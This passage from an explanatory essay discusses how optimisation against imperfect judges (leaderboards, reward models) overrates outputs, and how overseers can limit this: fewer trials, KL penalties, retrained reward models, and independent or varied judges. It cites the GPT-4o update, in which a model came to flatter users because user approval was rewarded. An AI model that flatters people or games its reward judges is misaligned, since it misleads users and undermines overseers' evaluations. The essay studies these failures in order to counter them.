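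Another approach is to reduce the number of trials. Singh and colleagues recommend that a leaderboard allow each company only about three private versions at a time and publish every score. In the example of the identical copies, the best of three would score about nine points too high on average, instead of roughly 20. Publishing every score would also help, because readers could see how many versions a company had tried.

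Developers can limit trials in training by stopping early or by penalising a model for moving too far from its original responses. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty worked much like stopping early. It did not improve the true reward at any given distance, though they warn that this may depend on their settings. Aouad and colleagues suggest allowing a greater distance when there is more preference data. If pM is 500, as in the earlier example, their theory implies that choosing among more than roughly 1,000 to 3,000 responses adds little benefit.

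Such limits don't correct the judge's errors, and they also restrict the search for good responses. They work best where one organisation controls the whole process. A company can decide how long to train a model, but it can't stop millions of people from trying different messages on it after its release.

Faster revision closes each opening sooner. Developers can collect new human judgements during training and train a new reward model on them, so that the judge learns about the responses it now receives. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their formula for reinforcement learning. If k successive judges each cover an equal part of the distance d, the true reward becomes d(α − β ln d + β ln k). Because the extra term is βd ln k, going from one judge to two adds as much reward as going from two to four.

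This estimate assumes that every new judge is as good as the first and that the distances add up. Using two judges instead of one would then double the highest true reward, and using four would double it again, which cannot continue for long. The researchers did not test the estimate, and they expect it to fail beyond some number of rounds. The estimate also leaves α unchanged, so new judges would not remove ordinary noise.

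New judges also would not correct a mistake that the human raters keep making. If raters prefer flattery, a reward model trained on their latest ratings will score it highly too. The GPT-4o update was a revision based on recent user feedback. Frequent revision protects an overseer only if the revisions use some evidence of harm, and not just the approval that selection is already exploiting.

Varied judges can supply such evidence, because an output that fools one may not fool another. If four judges make independent, normally distributed errors with the same spread, averaging their ratings halves the spread. As with the single essay judge, a process that tested 100 variants before the spread was halved would then need to test about 2.2 million to achieve the same overrating. If the judges' errors instead have a correlation of 0.5, it would need only about 800.

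Making judges independent therefore helps more than adding judges, but it is hard to do. Reward models trained on the same preferences are likely to share many errors. Aouad and colleagues cite research that found that combining several reward models reduced exploitation without eliminating it. Varied judges may also select for more general tricks, just as a wider range of opponents produced more general programs in Core War. It probably helps to use judges that rely on different kinds of evidence, such as users' ratings, tests of factual accuracy and assessments by experts who spend hours with a model.

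How an overseer combines these judgements also matters. OpenAI had both user ratings and expert opinions before it released the GPT-4o update, and it let the ratings outweigh the experts' doubts. It later committed to blocking a release over such doubts even when user trials look good. If any judge can block a release, a variant has to satisfy all of them, which makes exploitation harder. But a mistake by any judge can also block a good update.
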